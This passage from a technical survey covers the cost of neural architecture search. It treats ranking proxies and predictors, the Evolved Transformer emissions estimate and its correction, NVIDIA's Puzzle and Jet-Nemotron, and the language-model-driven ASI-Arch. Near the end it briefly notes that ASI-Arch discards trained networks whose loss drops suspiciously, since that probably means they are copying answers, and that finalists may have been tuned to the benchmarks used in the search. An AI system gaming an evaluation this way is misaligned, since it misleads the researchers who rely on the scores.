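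Shared weights can still be useful when their scores are unreliable, because the ranking only has to produce a shortlist. The final network doesn't use the shared weights, and training a few of the top candidates separately will expose most of the bad ones. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison on CIFAR-10, shared weights gave a better final network than early stopping for about the same compute. *LESS* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that uses a shared network and takes minutes.

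### Reduced training and learned predictors

Candidates can also be trained separately with less compute without changing their ranking too much. Zhou and colleagues compared 200 reduced training settings and built EcoNAS around the ones that best preserved the final ranking. Like the AmoebaNet search, EcoNAS uses evolution, but it trains every new candidate only briefly at first, then continues training the promising ones. The search took 8 GPU-days, almost 400 times fewer than AmoebaNet's 3,150, although AmoebaNet's figure is for old K40 GPUs. EcoNAS shares no weights between candidates, so it avoids the ranking problem described above.

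A predictor goes further by estimating the accuracy of networks that the search never trains at all. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, describe a version with three steps:

1. Train a number of random networks and record their validation accuracy.
2. Fit a regression model that predicts accuracy from the description of a network, and apply it to a large number of other random networks.
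3. Train the networks with the highest predictions and keep the one with the best validation accuracy.

On NAS-Bench-101, this method needed less than a twentieth as many trained networks as the evolutionary search from AmoebaNet, and on ImageNet it was competitive with ProxylessNAS. Because the last step trains the finalists separately, overestimating a candidate's accuracy wastes a training run but doesn't decide the result. An underestimate is harder to notice because the search never trains that candidate. *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2026) addresses the trade-off between discarding more candidates and keeping the strong ones.

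The training runs in the first step take the most compute. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *RANK-NOSH* that fitting a predictor usually requires training hundreds of networks from scratch. At 4 GPU-hours each, 300 networks would take 50 GPU-days, far more than DARTS needs. Wang and colleagues therefore use successive halving on these networks too. Because the resulting accuracies come from different amounts of training and are hard to compare directly, they train the predictor to pick the better of two networks instead of predicting each one's accuracy.

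### Scores from untrained networks

Zero-cost proxies score networks without training them. A simple one sends a single batch of images through a network with random weights, calculates how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and adds up the sizes of these slopes. A high total is supposed to indicate that the network will learn well. Calculating the score takes about as much compute as one training step, whereas a 200-epoch training run on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100 images takes 100,000 steps.

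Such a sum tends to grow with the number of weights, and larger networks are often more accurate, so a proxy can look informative when it mostly measures size. The ICLR Blog Track post *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2022) found that two trivial measures, the number of weights and the number of operations per image, were consistently competitive with purpose-built proxies. Proxies that use no data performed very inconsistently across tasks.

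A score that rises with network size is of little use when all the candidates must fit the same memory limit, and it misleads when large networks do worse. For instance, oversized networks seem to have lowered accuracy in Argonne's larger search space for the cancer task Uno, so a proxy that favoured large networks would probably have chosen some of the worst candidates there.

Later studies confirmed that these proxy scores are reliable only under certain conditions. *Extensible and Efficient Proxy for Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Li and colleagues) criticises existing proxies for adapting poorly to new search spaces and tasks. *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features* (Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) describes them as poorly understood and biased by properties of the network, and proposes using simple features of the network's graph instead, such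 as the number of operations of each type.

The proxies seem more useful when combined with other evidence. Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, collected the scores of 13 proxies on 28 tasks so that other researchers could study how to combine them. White, Zela and colleagues, in *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*, compared 31 prediction methods, from learning curves to zero-cost proxies, and found that some combinations predicted better than any single method. *FENAS* (2026) puts the scores of several proxies on a common scale and uses a very small number of trained networks to learn how much to weight each score on a given task.

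### Correcting cheap scores with trained candidates

In October 2026, Feuerriegel, in *Prediction-powered Neural Architecture Search*, applied a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to this problem. The method combines a large set of cheap predictions with a small set of true measurements. In its basic form, it estimates an average as

(1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)).

The first sum runs over all N candidates and uses only the score f, which takes little compute to calculate. The second runs over the n trained candidates and measures how far f was from their true results y. If the score is too high by the same amount everywhere, the second term cancels the error. If the score is nearly right, the differences between y and f are small and similar, so a few trained candidates are enough to estimate them well.

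The same correction works for rankings. In an invented example, a proxy ranks the larger network higher in 90% of 100,000 pairs of untrained candidates. Among pairs of trained candidates, it ranks the larger one higher in 88% of cases, but the larger one is better in only 60%. The corrected estimate of how often the larger network is better across the whole set is 90% + (60% − 88%) = 62%, so the search should give size much less weight than the proxy does.

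Feuerriegel's method, PPNAS, uses proxies to order many pairs of candidates and trains a predictor on these comparisons. It corrects systematic differences between the proxy ranking and the true ranking by using the candidates that were trained. In complete searches limited to training a few networks, PPNAS achieved state-of-the-art results.

The basic correction assumes that the trained candidates are typical of the rest. If a search trains only the networks that a proxy ranks highest, the results give information about the proxy's errors on those networks but very little about the good networks it ranked too low. The search therefore also has to train some candidates that look unpromising.

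## The energy used by the Evolved Transformer search

Outsiders can easily misjudge how much compute a search used to evaluate its candidates. In 2019 Google researchers published the Evolved Transformer, a translation network found by architecture search, and a group at the University of Massachusetts estimated that the search had emitted as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. Google later put the emissions 88 times lower, mainly because each candidate had received a much smaller training run than the estimate assumed.

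### Evolution that starts from the transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search for an improvement on the transformer, which people had designed two years earlier. The search space resembles NASNet's. It has one cell for the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and one for the decoder, which writes the translation. Together the two cells have 14 blocks, enough to represent the transformer exactly, and the space contains 7.3 × 10^115 descriptions.

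The search used AmoebaNet's evolutionary method, except that it removed the worst of 30 randomly drawn networks instead of the oldest in the population. The starting population also included the transformer. In trial searches that So and colleagues started from random networks, the best result had an average perplexity of 5.23, worse than the transformer's 4.75. Searches that started from the transformer reached 4.50.

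Training one candidate fully on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences took about 10 hours on a TPU v2 chip. The researchers tried training on part of the data and stopping very early, but neither predicted the final quality well enough. They therefore built early stopping into the evolution:

1. The first 5,000 candidates train for 60,000 steps each. The average score of the current population then becomes the first hurdle.
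2. Among the next 5,000, any candidate that beats the hurdle after 60,000 steps trains for another 60,000. The average score of the longest-trained networks becomes the second hurdle.
3. Among the last 5,000, candidates that beat both hurdles train for a further 120,000 steps, or 240,000 in total.

The search covered about 15,000 candidates in 979 million training steps. Training every candidate for 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion, so the hurdles cut the number of training steps by 73%. More than 13,000 candidates never passed the first hurdle. The first 60,000 steps of each candidate's training account for about 900 million of the total, and longer runs added only about 80 million. After the search, So and colleagues trained the top 20 candidates for 300,000 steps each and named the best one the Evolved Transformer.

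BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches human ones. With about 7 million weights, the Evolved Transformer scored 22.0 on BLEU and the transformer scored 21.3. With over 200 million weights, the gap was smaller, with scores of 29.0 and 28.8. An Evolved Transformer with 131 million weights scored 28.9, slightly higher than the large transformer, despite having 38% fewer weights. The best version set a record of 29.8, 0.1 above the previous one.

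### The estimate of 626,155 pounds

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, wanted researchers to report the energy and money that language models take to develop. They had no access to Google's records, so they estimated the emissions of the search from published figures:

1. The search took 979 million training steps.
2. The large version of the transformer had taken 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on a machine with eight P100 GPUs. At that speed, the search would take 979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 84 = 274,120 hours on such a machine, or 2.2 million GPU-hours.
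3. The machine draws 1,515.43 watts. An average data centre uses 1.58 times as much electricity as its computers do, mostly because of cooling. The search would therefore use 274,120 × 1.51543 × 1.58 = 656,347 kilowatt-hours.
4. Generating a kilowatt-hour in the United States emitted 0.954 pounds of CO2-equivalent on average, which gives 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons.

Equating the search's emissions with the lifetime emissions of five cars is arithmetically correct, since Strubell and colleagues put one car's total, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds. The 2.2 million GPU-hours would be about 91,000 GPU-days, four times the highest figure for Zoph and Le's 2016 search.

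The main mistake was in the second step, because the search had not trained large transformers. The same table has another row for the search, based on the 10 hours that a small transformer needs on one TPU. That row gives 32,623 TPU-hours, which is almost exactly right (the division comes to 32,633). But Google had not published the chip's power draw, so Strubell and colleagues left the emissions blank. The estimated rental cost for the same search is more than 20 times higher in the GPU row.

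### The correction

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. All three researchers behind the search co-wrote the paper, so the group knew what the search had run. Most of the group also worked for Google, which had an interest in a lower number. Strubell gave suggestions on the paper.

They first changed only the training each candidate received, keeping the GPUs and the average data centre the same. The search used the small transformer as its standard size. This model takes 12 hours to train for 100,000 steps on eight P100s, so each step is 2.33 times as fast. The search also processed 4,096 word pieces per step instead of 32,768, which needs one GPU instead of eight. Together these changes reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7.

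The rest of the correction comes from the hardware and the data centre. A TPU v2 ran the search 3.6 times as fast as a P100. It drew slightly more power, 208 watts compared with the 189 watts per GPU that Strubell and colleagues had estimated. Google's data centre in Georgia also had much less energy overhead than average. The table applies the changes one at a time.

| Change to the estimate | Reduction factor | Emissions afterwards |
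|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 t |
| Small transformer instead of the large one | 2.33 | 122 t |
| One eighth of the data per step | 8 | 15.2 t |
| TPU v2 chips instead of P100s | 3.28 | 4.6 t |
| Overhead of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.44 | 3.2 t |
| Georgia's electricity instead of the US average | 1.004 | 3.2 t |

The chips and the data centre together account for a factor of 4.7, which Google rounds to 5, and 18.7 × 4.7 is about 88. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, a follow-up by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), also lists the carbon intensity of the electricity as a reason for the gap, but carbon intensity made almost no difference.

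The corrected search used 7.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). The correction contains small errors, such as 117,780 P100-hours where its figures give 117,480, but they don't affect the result. It also assumes 200 chips running for 6.8 days, while So and colleagues report 270 workers. With 270 chips, the same work would take about five days and use the same energy.

The original estimate also understated the power drawn by P100s. It assumed 189 watts each, but the Google group measured an average of 271 watts, including all supporting equipment. The search would therefore have used more energy on P100s than in the corrected calculation.

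### Why the evaluation sets the cost

The paper on the search, by So and colleagues, was easy to misread. They wrote that they had found no adequate proxy for the translation task and had searched on it directly. They did use the translation dataset, but with small candidate models and small batches. Patterson and colleagues, who call this setup a small proxy task, agree that the details needed to understand it were scattered across several parts of the paper.

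*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that helps locate the error in Strubell's 2019 estimate. In the formula, the resources needed to produce a result are proportional to E × D × H, where E is the resources used to process one example, D is the amount of data, and H is the number of experiments. Strubell, who is also an author of the 2025 paper, had the number of training runs right, but the estimate of E was 2.33 times too high and that of D was 8 times too high.

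This calculation does not use the size of the final network. If Google had trained every candidate at the large size with the large batches, the search would have used about 140 MWh on the same chips and could still have returned the same network.

Many readers also mistook the cost of the search for the cost of training one model. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this began when one of the 2019 authors posted the table on Twitter and the press picked it up. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles from 2025 about ChatGPT's energy use, and 9% still claimed that training a language model emits as much as five cars.

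Training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer on Google's TPUs takes about 30 kilowatt-hours, so the search used as much energy as 250 such training runs. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) gives a ratio of about 1,300, but it compares emissions instead of energy and assumes that the training runs in Iowa, on much cleaner electricity than the search used in Georgia.

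### When a search pays for itself

A search runs once, but people can train the resulting network many times. Suppose that the search uses energy S, one training run of the old design uses E, and the new design saves a fraction f of that. The search has paid for itself after

n = S ÷ (f × E)

training runs. The table gives n for a search that used 7.5 MWh, rounded up to whole runs.

| Energy to train the old design | Saves 5% | Saves 10% | Saves 25% | Saves 50% |
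|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kWh | 3,750 | 1,875 | 750 | 375 |
| 1 MWh | 150 | 75 | 30 | 15 |
| 100 MWh | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows the case the search was designed for. On TPUs, the large transformer takes 40 kilowatt-hours to train for translation, and an Evolved Transformer of equal quality takes 30, or 25% less. At that rate, it takes about 750 training runs to save as much energy as the search used. The 2022 paper's claim that a search is a net gain after "more than a few" runs holds only for much larger models.

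Google used the Evolved Transformer in a chatbot called Meena, which took 232 MWh to train. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the design saved 48.5 tons of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted. This implies that Meena would otherwise have needed about 350 MWh, so the design cut its training energy by a third. If the design saved only the 25% measured on translation, the saving would be about 77 MWh, still ten times the energy used by the search.

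Both the original estimate and the correction count only the main search. So and colleagues had first run 18 smaller searches to test their method, which took about 8 billion training steps in total, eight times as many as the main search. If every step used the same energy, all the searches together used about 68 MWh. The energy saved in training Meena alone would still exceed that, but only narrowly if the saving was 25%. For translation networks, the number of training runs needed to save as much energy as the searches used would rise from 750 to about 6,800.

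A more serious objection is that many architectures found by search are little used afterwards. The Evolved Transformer is a partial example. Of the five large language models in the 2021 paper, only Meena is credited with savings from the design, and Luccioni and colleagues note that language models still build on the original transformer. If only one search in ten produces a design that people reuse, that design's savings have to offset the energy used by all ten, and every number in the table becomes ten times as large.

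Some designs found by architecture search do spread. The 2021 paper cites EfficientNet and EfficientDet, two families of image networks whose code people had copied on GitHub more than 4,000 times. That count doesn't measure training runs, so it is weak evidence of the energy saved. Google's next search for a better transformer used 6.2 MWh and found Primer. According to *Primer* (2021), a version with 500 million weights matched a standard language model while using 4.2 times less compute for training. At that ratio, using Primer for a single training run that would otherwise take a little over 8 MWh would save as much energy as the search used.

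A new design can also save energy when people use the trained network. If using the network takes nine times as much energy as training it, cutting both by 10% saves ten times as much energy as cutting training alone by 10%. A widely used network could therefore save as much energy as its search used, even if nobody trained it again.

Lower costs may also lead people to train more or larger models, which is known as a rebound effect. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the impact of a decade of published models. They found that energy use had grown exponentially despite better hardware and cleaner electricity, and they suspect a rebound effect. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues had predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade.

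### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies measure energy use while the computation runs instead of reconstructing it afterwards, but the measuring tools can be inaccurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compared readings from Code Carbon, a widely used program, with those from a power meter, and corrected the program's overestimate of the energy used by memory.

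The most detailed measurements cover the whole development of language models, during which researchers vary many things besides architecture. Morrison and colleagues (2025) recorded 813 development runs for a series of models with up to 13 billion weights. These runs used 459 MWh, about 60 times as much as the Evolved Transformer search, and caused roughly half as many emissions as the final training.

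*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) did the same for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Its development used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours (12,300 MWh) and emitted 4,251 tons. The final training runs used 1.9 gigawatt-hours. Judging by their emissions, experiments and failed runs used about 8.3 gigawatt-hours, 1,100 times the energy of Google's search. Generating training data used most of the rest.

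Experiments and failed runs made up 82% of the GPU-hours, not counting data generation. The 2026 paper compares this with about 50% in the 2025 study. But the 2025 figures put development at half the amount used for final training, or a third of the total, so the share rose more than the comparison suggests. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. They expect that using language models to refine training recipes could raise the share further.

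## Searching for variants of a trained language model: Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron

The Evolved Transformer search could try about 15,000 candidates because even full training took only about ten hours on one chip. Large language models take far longer to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took over 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs, according to NVIDIA. That is 87,500 GPU-days, about four times the highest estimate for Zoph and Le's whole 2016 search, and on much faster chips. A cluster of 4,000 GPUs would need about three weeks for one such run and six years for a hundred.

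Two NVIDIA methods start from a trained model, the parent, and search for a more efficient variant. Puzzle (2024) swaps individual layers for more efficient ones, while Jet-Nemotron (2025) replaces most of the parent's attention layers.

### 10^138 models from 4,320 parts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of a transformer first applies attention, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and then a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. As the model writes, it stores the data that attention needs about earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a cache that grows with the length of the text.

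Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers. They allowed 6 options for the attention in each layer: 8, 4, 2 or 1 sets of keys and values, a single linear layer, or nothing at all. The feed-forward part had 9 options: its full width, six smaller widths from 87% down to 10%, a linear layer, or nothing. This makes 6 × 9 = 54 versions of each layer and

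54^80 ≈ 4 × 10^138

possible models. But there are only 54 × 80 = 4,320 versions of single layers, including the 80 originals, and Puzzle evaluates those instead of whole models.

Puzzle further reduces the number of parts to train by training the attention and feed-forward replacements separately and combining them afterwards. The original parts and the empty ones need no training, which leaves 4 attention and 7 feed-forward options per layer, or 11 × 80 = 880 parts. In a smaller test with 32 layers, each with 6 attention and 12 feed-forward options, the same approach reduced the number of parts to train from 2,304 to 448.

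Each replacement learns to imitate the original. It receives the same input as the parent's layer, and training reduces

L = MSE(o_parent, o_child) ÷ MSE(o_parent, 0),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two outputs. A perfect copy has a loss of 0, and a layer that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. The replacements do not depend on one another, so they can all train in parallel, and about a billion tokens of text are enough. Since each part belongs to one layer out of 80, training 880 of them takes at most about as much compute as training 11 complete models on a billion tokens each. The parent had trained on 15 trillion.

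### Choosing one version of each layer

To score a replacement, Puzzle puts it into the otherwise unchanged parent and measures how much the predictions change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p × log(p ÷ q),

where p is the parent's probability for a possible next token and q is the altered model's. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the score is the average over many positions in a text. It is 0 if the predictions are identical.

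Puzzle then estimates the harm to a complete model by adding up the scores of its layers. Finding the best model becomes an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ,

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every layer i, Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ T, and Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢⱼ + b kᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ ≤ M.

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if layer i uses version j and 0 otherwise, sᵢⱼ is the harm score, and tᵢⱼ is the running time measured on the target hardware. The memory limit M must cover the weights, of size mᵢⱼ, and a cache of size kᵢⱼ for each of the b texts the model handles at once. A standard solver finds a good answer within seconds, so the same trained parts can be reused for many chips and limits.

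In an invented example, a parent model has three layers that take 10 milliseconds each. Each layer can be kept, replaced with a slim version that takes 6 milliseconds, or skipped, which takes no time. The finished model may take at most 18 milliseconds.

| | Harm of slim version | Harm of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 9 | 40 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 20 |

Each of the three layers can be kept, slimmed or skipped, so there are 3³ = 27 possible models but only six replacements to score. The model with all three layers slimmed takes exactly 18 milliseconds and has an estimated harm of 15. The best model keeps layer 1, skips layer 2 and slims layer 3, which takes 16 milliseconds and has an estimated harm of 11.

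Dividing the time equally between the layers would have missed this solution. Bercovich and colleagues tested a greedy method that starts with equal shares and passes on any time a layer saves. The resulting model scored 70.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while the model from the integer program scored 78.4% at the same speed. Choosing the layer versions with the most weights gave 23.1%, about the score expected from guessing.

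### When harms do not add up

Adding the scores assumes that a replacement does the same harm whatever happens to the other layers. In the example, skipping layer 2 changes the input to layer 3, and the slim version of layer 3 was never trained on such input. If the real harm of the combination were 18 instead of 11, slimming all three layers might have been better.

*When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (Xu and Yu, 2026) tested the assumption on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers. When 2 to 6 layers were replaced at random, the median ratio of actual to predicted harm was 1.00. But a tight time limit forces many more replacements, and the sums became misleading in that case. Xu and Yu compared the additive program with one that also used measurements of 4,053 pairs of replacements. The table shows the perplexity of the resulting models after final training, compared with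 16.9 for the parent.

| Running time allowed, relative to parent | Additive program | Program with pair measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| 80% | 21.7 | 20.9 |
| 70% | 27.6 | 24.2 |
| 65% | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| 60% | 60.9 | 32.5 |

At 60%, the additive program had removed attention from nine adjacent layers. Each removal looked harmless by itself. The program with pair measurements never made the same replacement in more than three layers in a row.

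A simple rule prevents much of the damage without new measurements. On two DeiT image transformers, Xu and Yu allowed at most two removals in any three adjacent layers. At tight limits, the rule reduced the additive program's accuracy gap behind the other program from between 5.8 and 17.5 percentage points to between 0.7 and 5.2.

Training the assembled model as a whole can also repair the damage, because the layers adapt to one another. How well this works depends on the architecture. At a limit of 45%, final training reduced the additive program's deficit from 16.6 points to 1.2 on Swin-T, another image transformer, but only from 37.4 to 16.1 on the larger DeiT.

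In Puzzle's final stage, the assembled model learns to match the parent's predictions and layer outputs. For the main Llama variant, this took 45 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the parent's training data. MMLU accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.2%, against the parent's 81.7%, so this training recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy. A variant of the 8-billion-weight Llama gained only 0.2 points on MMLU and stayed 3.9 points behind its parent, although its score on a conversation test almost fully recovered.

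### The models Puzzle produced

The main variant, Nemotron-51B, has 51 billion weights and fits on one H100 GPU. It generates up to 2.17 times as many tokens per second per GPU as its parent and kept an average of 98.4% of the parent's scores on 11 benchmarks. Its weakest result was in summarising news, where it kept 93.4%.

Random search came close to the best methods in the DARTS space, but a random combination of Puzzle's trained parts did much worse than Nemotron-51B. After 10 billion tokens of final training each, the random combination scored 66.0% on MMLU and Nemotron-51B scored 79.7%. Testing one random combination is weaker than a random search, which would keep the best of many. Bercovich and colleagues also trained the unaltered Llama architecture from random weights on 10 billion tokens. It scored 23.4%, so nearly all of the ability came from the inherited weights.

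NVIDIA has since used Puzzle on other parent models, including a Llama model with 405 billion weights, which became the basis of Nemotron-Ultra-253B. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) applies it to gpt-oss-120b. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The search removed 25% of the experts, mostly from later layers. Eighteen layers could attend to the whole text, and the search limited 8 of them to the latest 8,192 tokens.

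The researchers scored the attention replacements on a benchmark of questions about long documents. The usual harm score would have been a poor guide to this second change, because most next tokens depend mainly on nearby text. Even so, at the highest of three levels of reasoning effort, the finished model's accuracy on that benchmark was 40.8%, down from the parent's 46.8%.

On eight H100s, the new model, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, produces 1.63 times as many tokens per second as its parent on long texts and 1.22 times as many on short ones. It also generates 9% to 57% more tokens per answer, depending on the effort level, so it can handle at most 29% more requests. Its average accuracy matches the parent's at high effort and is 8% higher in relative terms at low effort. The model had extra reinforcement learning after the search, which may account for the improvement.

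*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a similar search for the number and size of experts in each layer of Nemotron 3 Super, one of NVIDIA's own models.

*Nemotron Elastic* (2025) introduced a newer NVIDIA method that replaces separate scores with small networks, called routers, that choose the sizes of a model's parts. *Star Elastic* (2026) used this method to train a parent model and two smaller versions together. As in DARTS, gradient descent adjusts a mixture of the options. It trains the model's weights at the same time, so the search can account for how the changes interact.

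*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports using Star Elastic to shrink a model from 120 to 74 billion weights. The router converged on an architecture within the first 8 billion of 120 billion training tokens. The whole process took about 64 hours on 128 GPUs, or roughly 8,200 GPU-hours. The average score on nine benchmarks fell from 57.6 to 54.7 before further training.

### Jet-Nemotron: deciding where attention is needed

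*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on attention. In ordinary, or full, attention, each token attends to every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. It is much faster on long texts but loses details, so many designers keep a few layers of full attention, usually at regular intervals.

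Gu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and froze its feed-forward weights during the search. They added a linear alternative to full attention in every layer, then trained the network with a random choice between the two at each step, so all placements of full attention shared one set of weights. There are 28 × 27 ÷ 2 = 378 ways to keep full attention in just two layers.

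Only a few layers mattered much, and they differed by task. The final model, Jet-Nemotron-2B, keeps full attention in layers 15 and 20, which are important for finding facts in a text. Layers 21 and 22, which help with multiple-choice questions, attend only to the latest 1,152 tokens. The other 24 layers use linear attention.

The researchers next compared existing types of linear attention and chose Gated DeltaNet. They then designed an improved version by hand, adding filters that change with the input. Finally, they tried nine combinations of its dimensions, all with the same cache size. The nine ran at almost the same speed, but their average accuracy in mathematics ranged from 31.3% to 34.8%.

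| Step | Designs trained | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Placing full attention | one shared network | 808 |
| Comparing types of linear attention | 5 | 3,120 |
| Testing the new type | 1 | 624 |
| Choosing dimensions | 9 | 5,616 |
| Training the final model | 1 | 8,160 |

The GPU time for the middle three steps is consistent with training 15 designs on 50 billion tokens each, at 624 GPU-hours per design. The whole search took 10,168 GPU-hours, or 424 GPU-days, which is about 13 days on the 32 GPUs used. That is more GPU time than the final training took, even though the search tried few designs.

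The next table compares the result with its parent and with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of similar size. Speed and cache size are for texts of about 64,000 tokens on one H100.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B (parent) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Jet-Nemotron-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (billions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Cache (megabytes) | 1,792 | 7,168 | 154 |
| Tokens per second | 241 | 61 | 2,885 |
| MMLU | 59.5% | 60.3% | 60.8% |
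| Mathematics, average | 38.4% | 42.3% | 49.6% |
| Finding facts in a text, average | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.2% |

The paper's best-known speedups, 47 times at this length and 53.6 times at four times the length, are relative to Qwen3. Jet-Nemotron-2B is 12 times as fast as its own parent. Its cache is about a twelfth the size, which lets the GPU handle more texts at once and read less data for each new token. The speedup is smaller on shorter texts, falling to 15.6 times over Qwen3 at 4,000 tokens.

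Some of the gain in accuracy comes from additional training, since the final model trained on 400 billion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. When Gu and colleagues continued training the parent on the same second-stage data, Jet-Nemotron-2B was still ahead by 2 to 3 points in each of four groups of tasks. It also has a third more weights than its parent, which may have helped.

### Staying close to the parent

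Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron can find only variants of the parent model, not designs that divide the work between layers in an entirely different way. Each replacement in Puzzle must have the same input and output sizes as the original layer and imitate what that layer does. Jet-Nemotron's search keeps the feed-forward weights frozen, which were trained with full attention.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their designs may not be the best for training from scratch. They argue that the method is still a useful filter, because a design that fails in this setting is unlikely to succeed in full training. But a good design could also fail because it doesn't suit the inherited weights.

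The published compute figures also exclude training the parent model, which took more than 2.1 million GPU-hours in the case of gpt-oss-puzzle-88B. If the parent already exists for other reasons, as it did here, the additional compute is the relevant figure for deciding whether to search. A group that wants a new kind of language model and has no suitable parent would have to train one in full first.

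## Searches in which language models write the architectures

Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron change parts of an existing model. A language model can also write a new architecture as program code. AmoebaNet's evolution swapped one operation for another from a fixed list, but a language model reads the parent architecture's code and rewrites it, so it can add a mechanism that isn't on any list. The search must still train each new program from random weights to find out how good it is.

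### ASI-Arch

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better forms of linear attention. It starts from DeltaNet, a hand-designed form that corrects its summary of the earlier text instead of only adding to it. Three agents, which are language models with different instructions, run the search:

1. The Researcher receives the code of one of the ten best designs so far, summaries of four others from the top 50, and notes from a collection based on about 100 papers. It writes a new design and a reason for it. Other checks reject designs that resemble earlier ones or let the network see future words.
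2. The Engineer trains the network and repairs the code if the run crashes. It stops any run that is less than half as fast as DeltaNet, and discards any network whose loss is more than 10% lower, since that probably means it is copying the answers.
3. The Analyzer compares the result with those of related designs and records its conclusions for later rounds.

The score that decides which designs become parents is

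fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score],

where σ is a function that flattens out for large improvements. The judge is another language model, which rates qualities such as novelty, elegance and efficiency. A third of the score is therefore an opinion, and its influence grows late in the search, when σ has flattened the other two terms.

Xu and colleagues tested the designs at three sizes.

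| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

Exploration took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per experiment. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours (833 GPU-days), less than NASNet's search. This was possible because the exploration stage used small models. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to weights times tokens, so a network in the final test, with about 65 times the weights and 15 times the tokens, needs about 975 times as much computation as one in the exploration stage.

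In the exploration stage, 1,350 of the 1,773 designs beat DeltaNet. About 150 designs went on to verification, and 105 of them beat the hand-designed baselines. The first version of the paper, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, reported 106. The current version gives 105, as does *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a broader system for AI research.

### Whether discoveries scale with compute

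Xu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. They conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. On average, the search found one successful design per 17 experiments, or per 95 GPU-hours of exploration.

However, random sampling would also produce a straight line. If every experiment has the same 6% chance of success, the number of successes grows in proportion to the number of experiments. The line suggests that the search had not run out of new designs, since the system rejects close copies. The average loss and benchmark scores of the best 50 designs kept improving, which is better evidence that the search was learning.

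The number of discoveries also depends on how many designs the researchers chose to verify. About 70% of those they verified passed. If the other 1,200 had been verified and passed at the same rate, the same search would have produced about 945 discoveries.

The improvements at the largest size were small. Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was 51.04% for DeltaNet, 51.38% for the hand-designed Mamba2, and 52.01% for the best of the five finalists. The best finalist therefore improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points and Mamba2 by 0.34, so the paper is correct that its best design's improvement was nearly three times as large. The weakest finalist scored 51.11%, below Mamba2.

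Part of the gain may come from choosing designs that suited the benchmarks used in the search. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on those benchmarks, but by 0.29 points on six that the search had not used.

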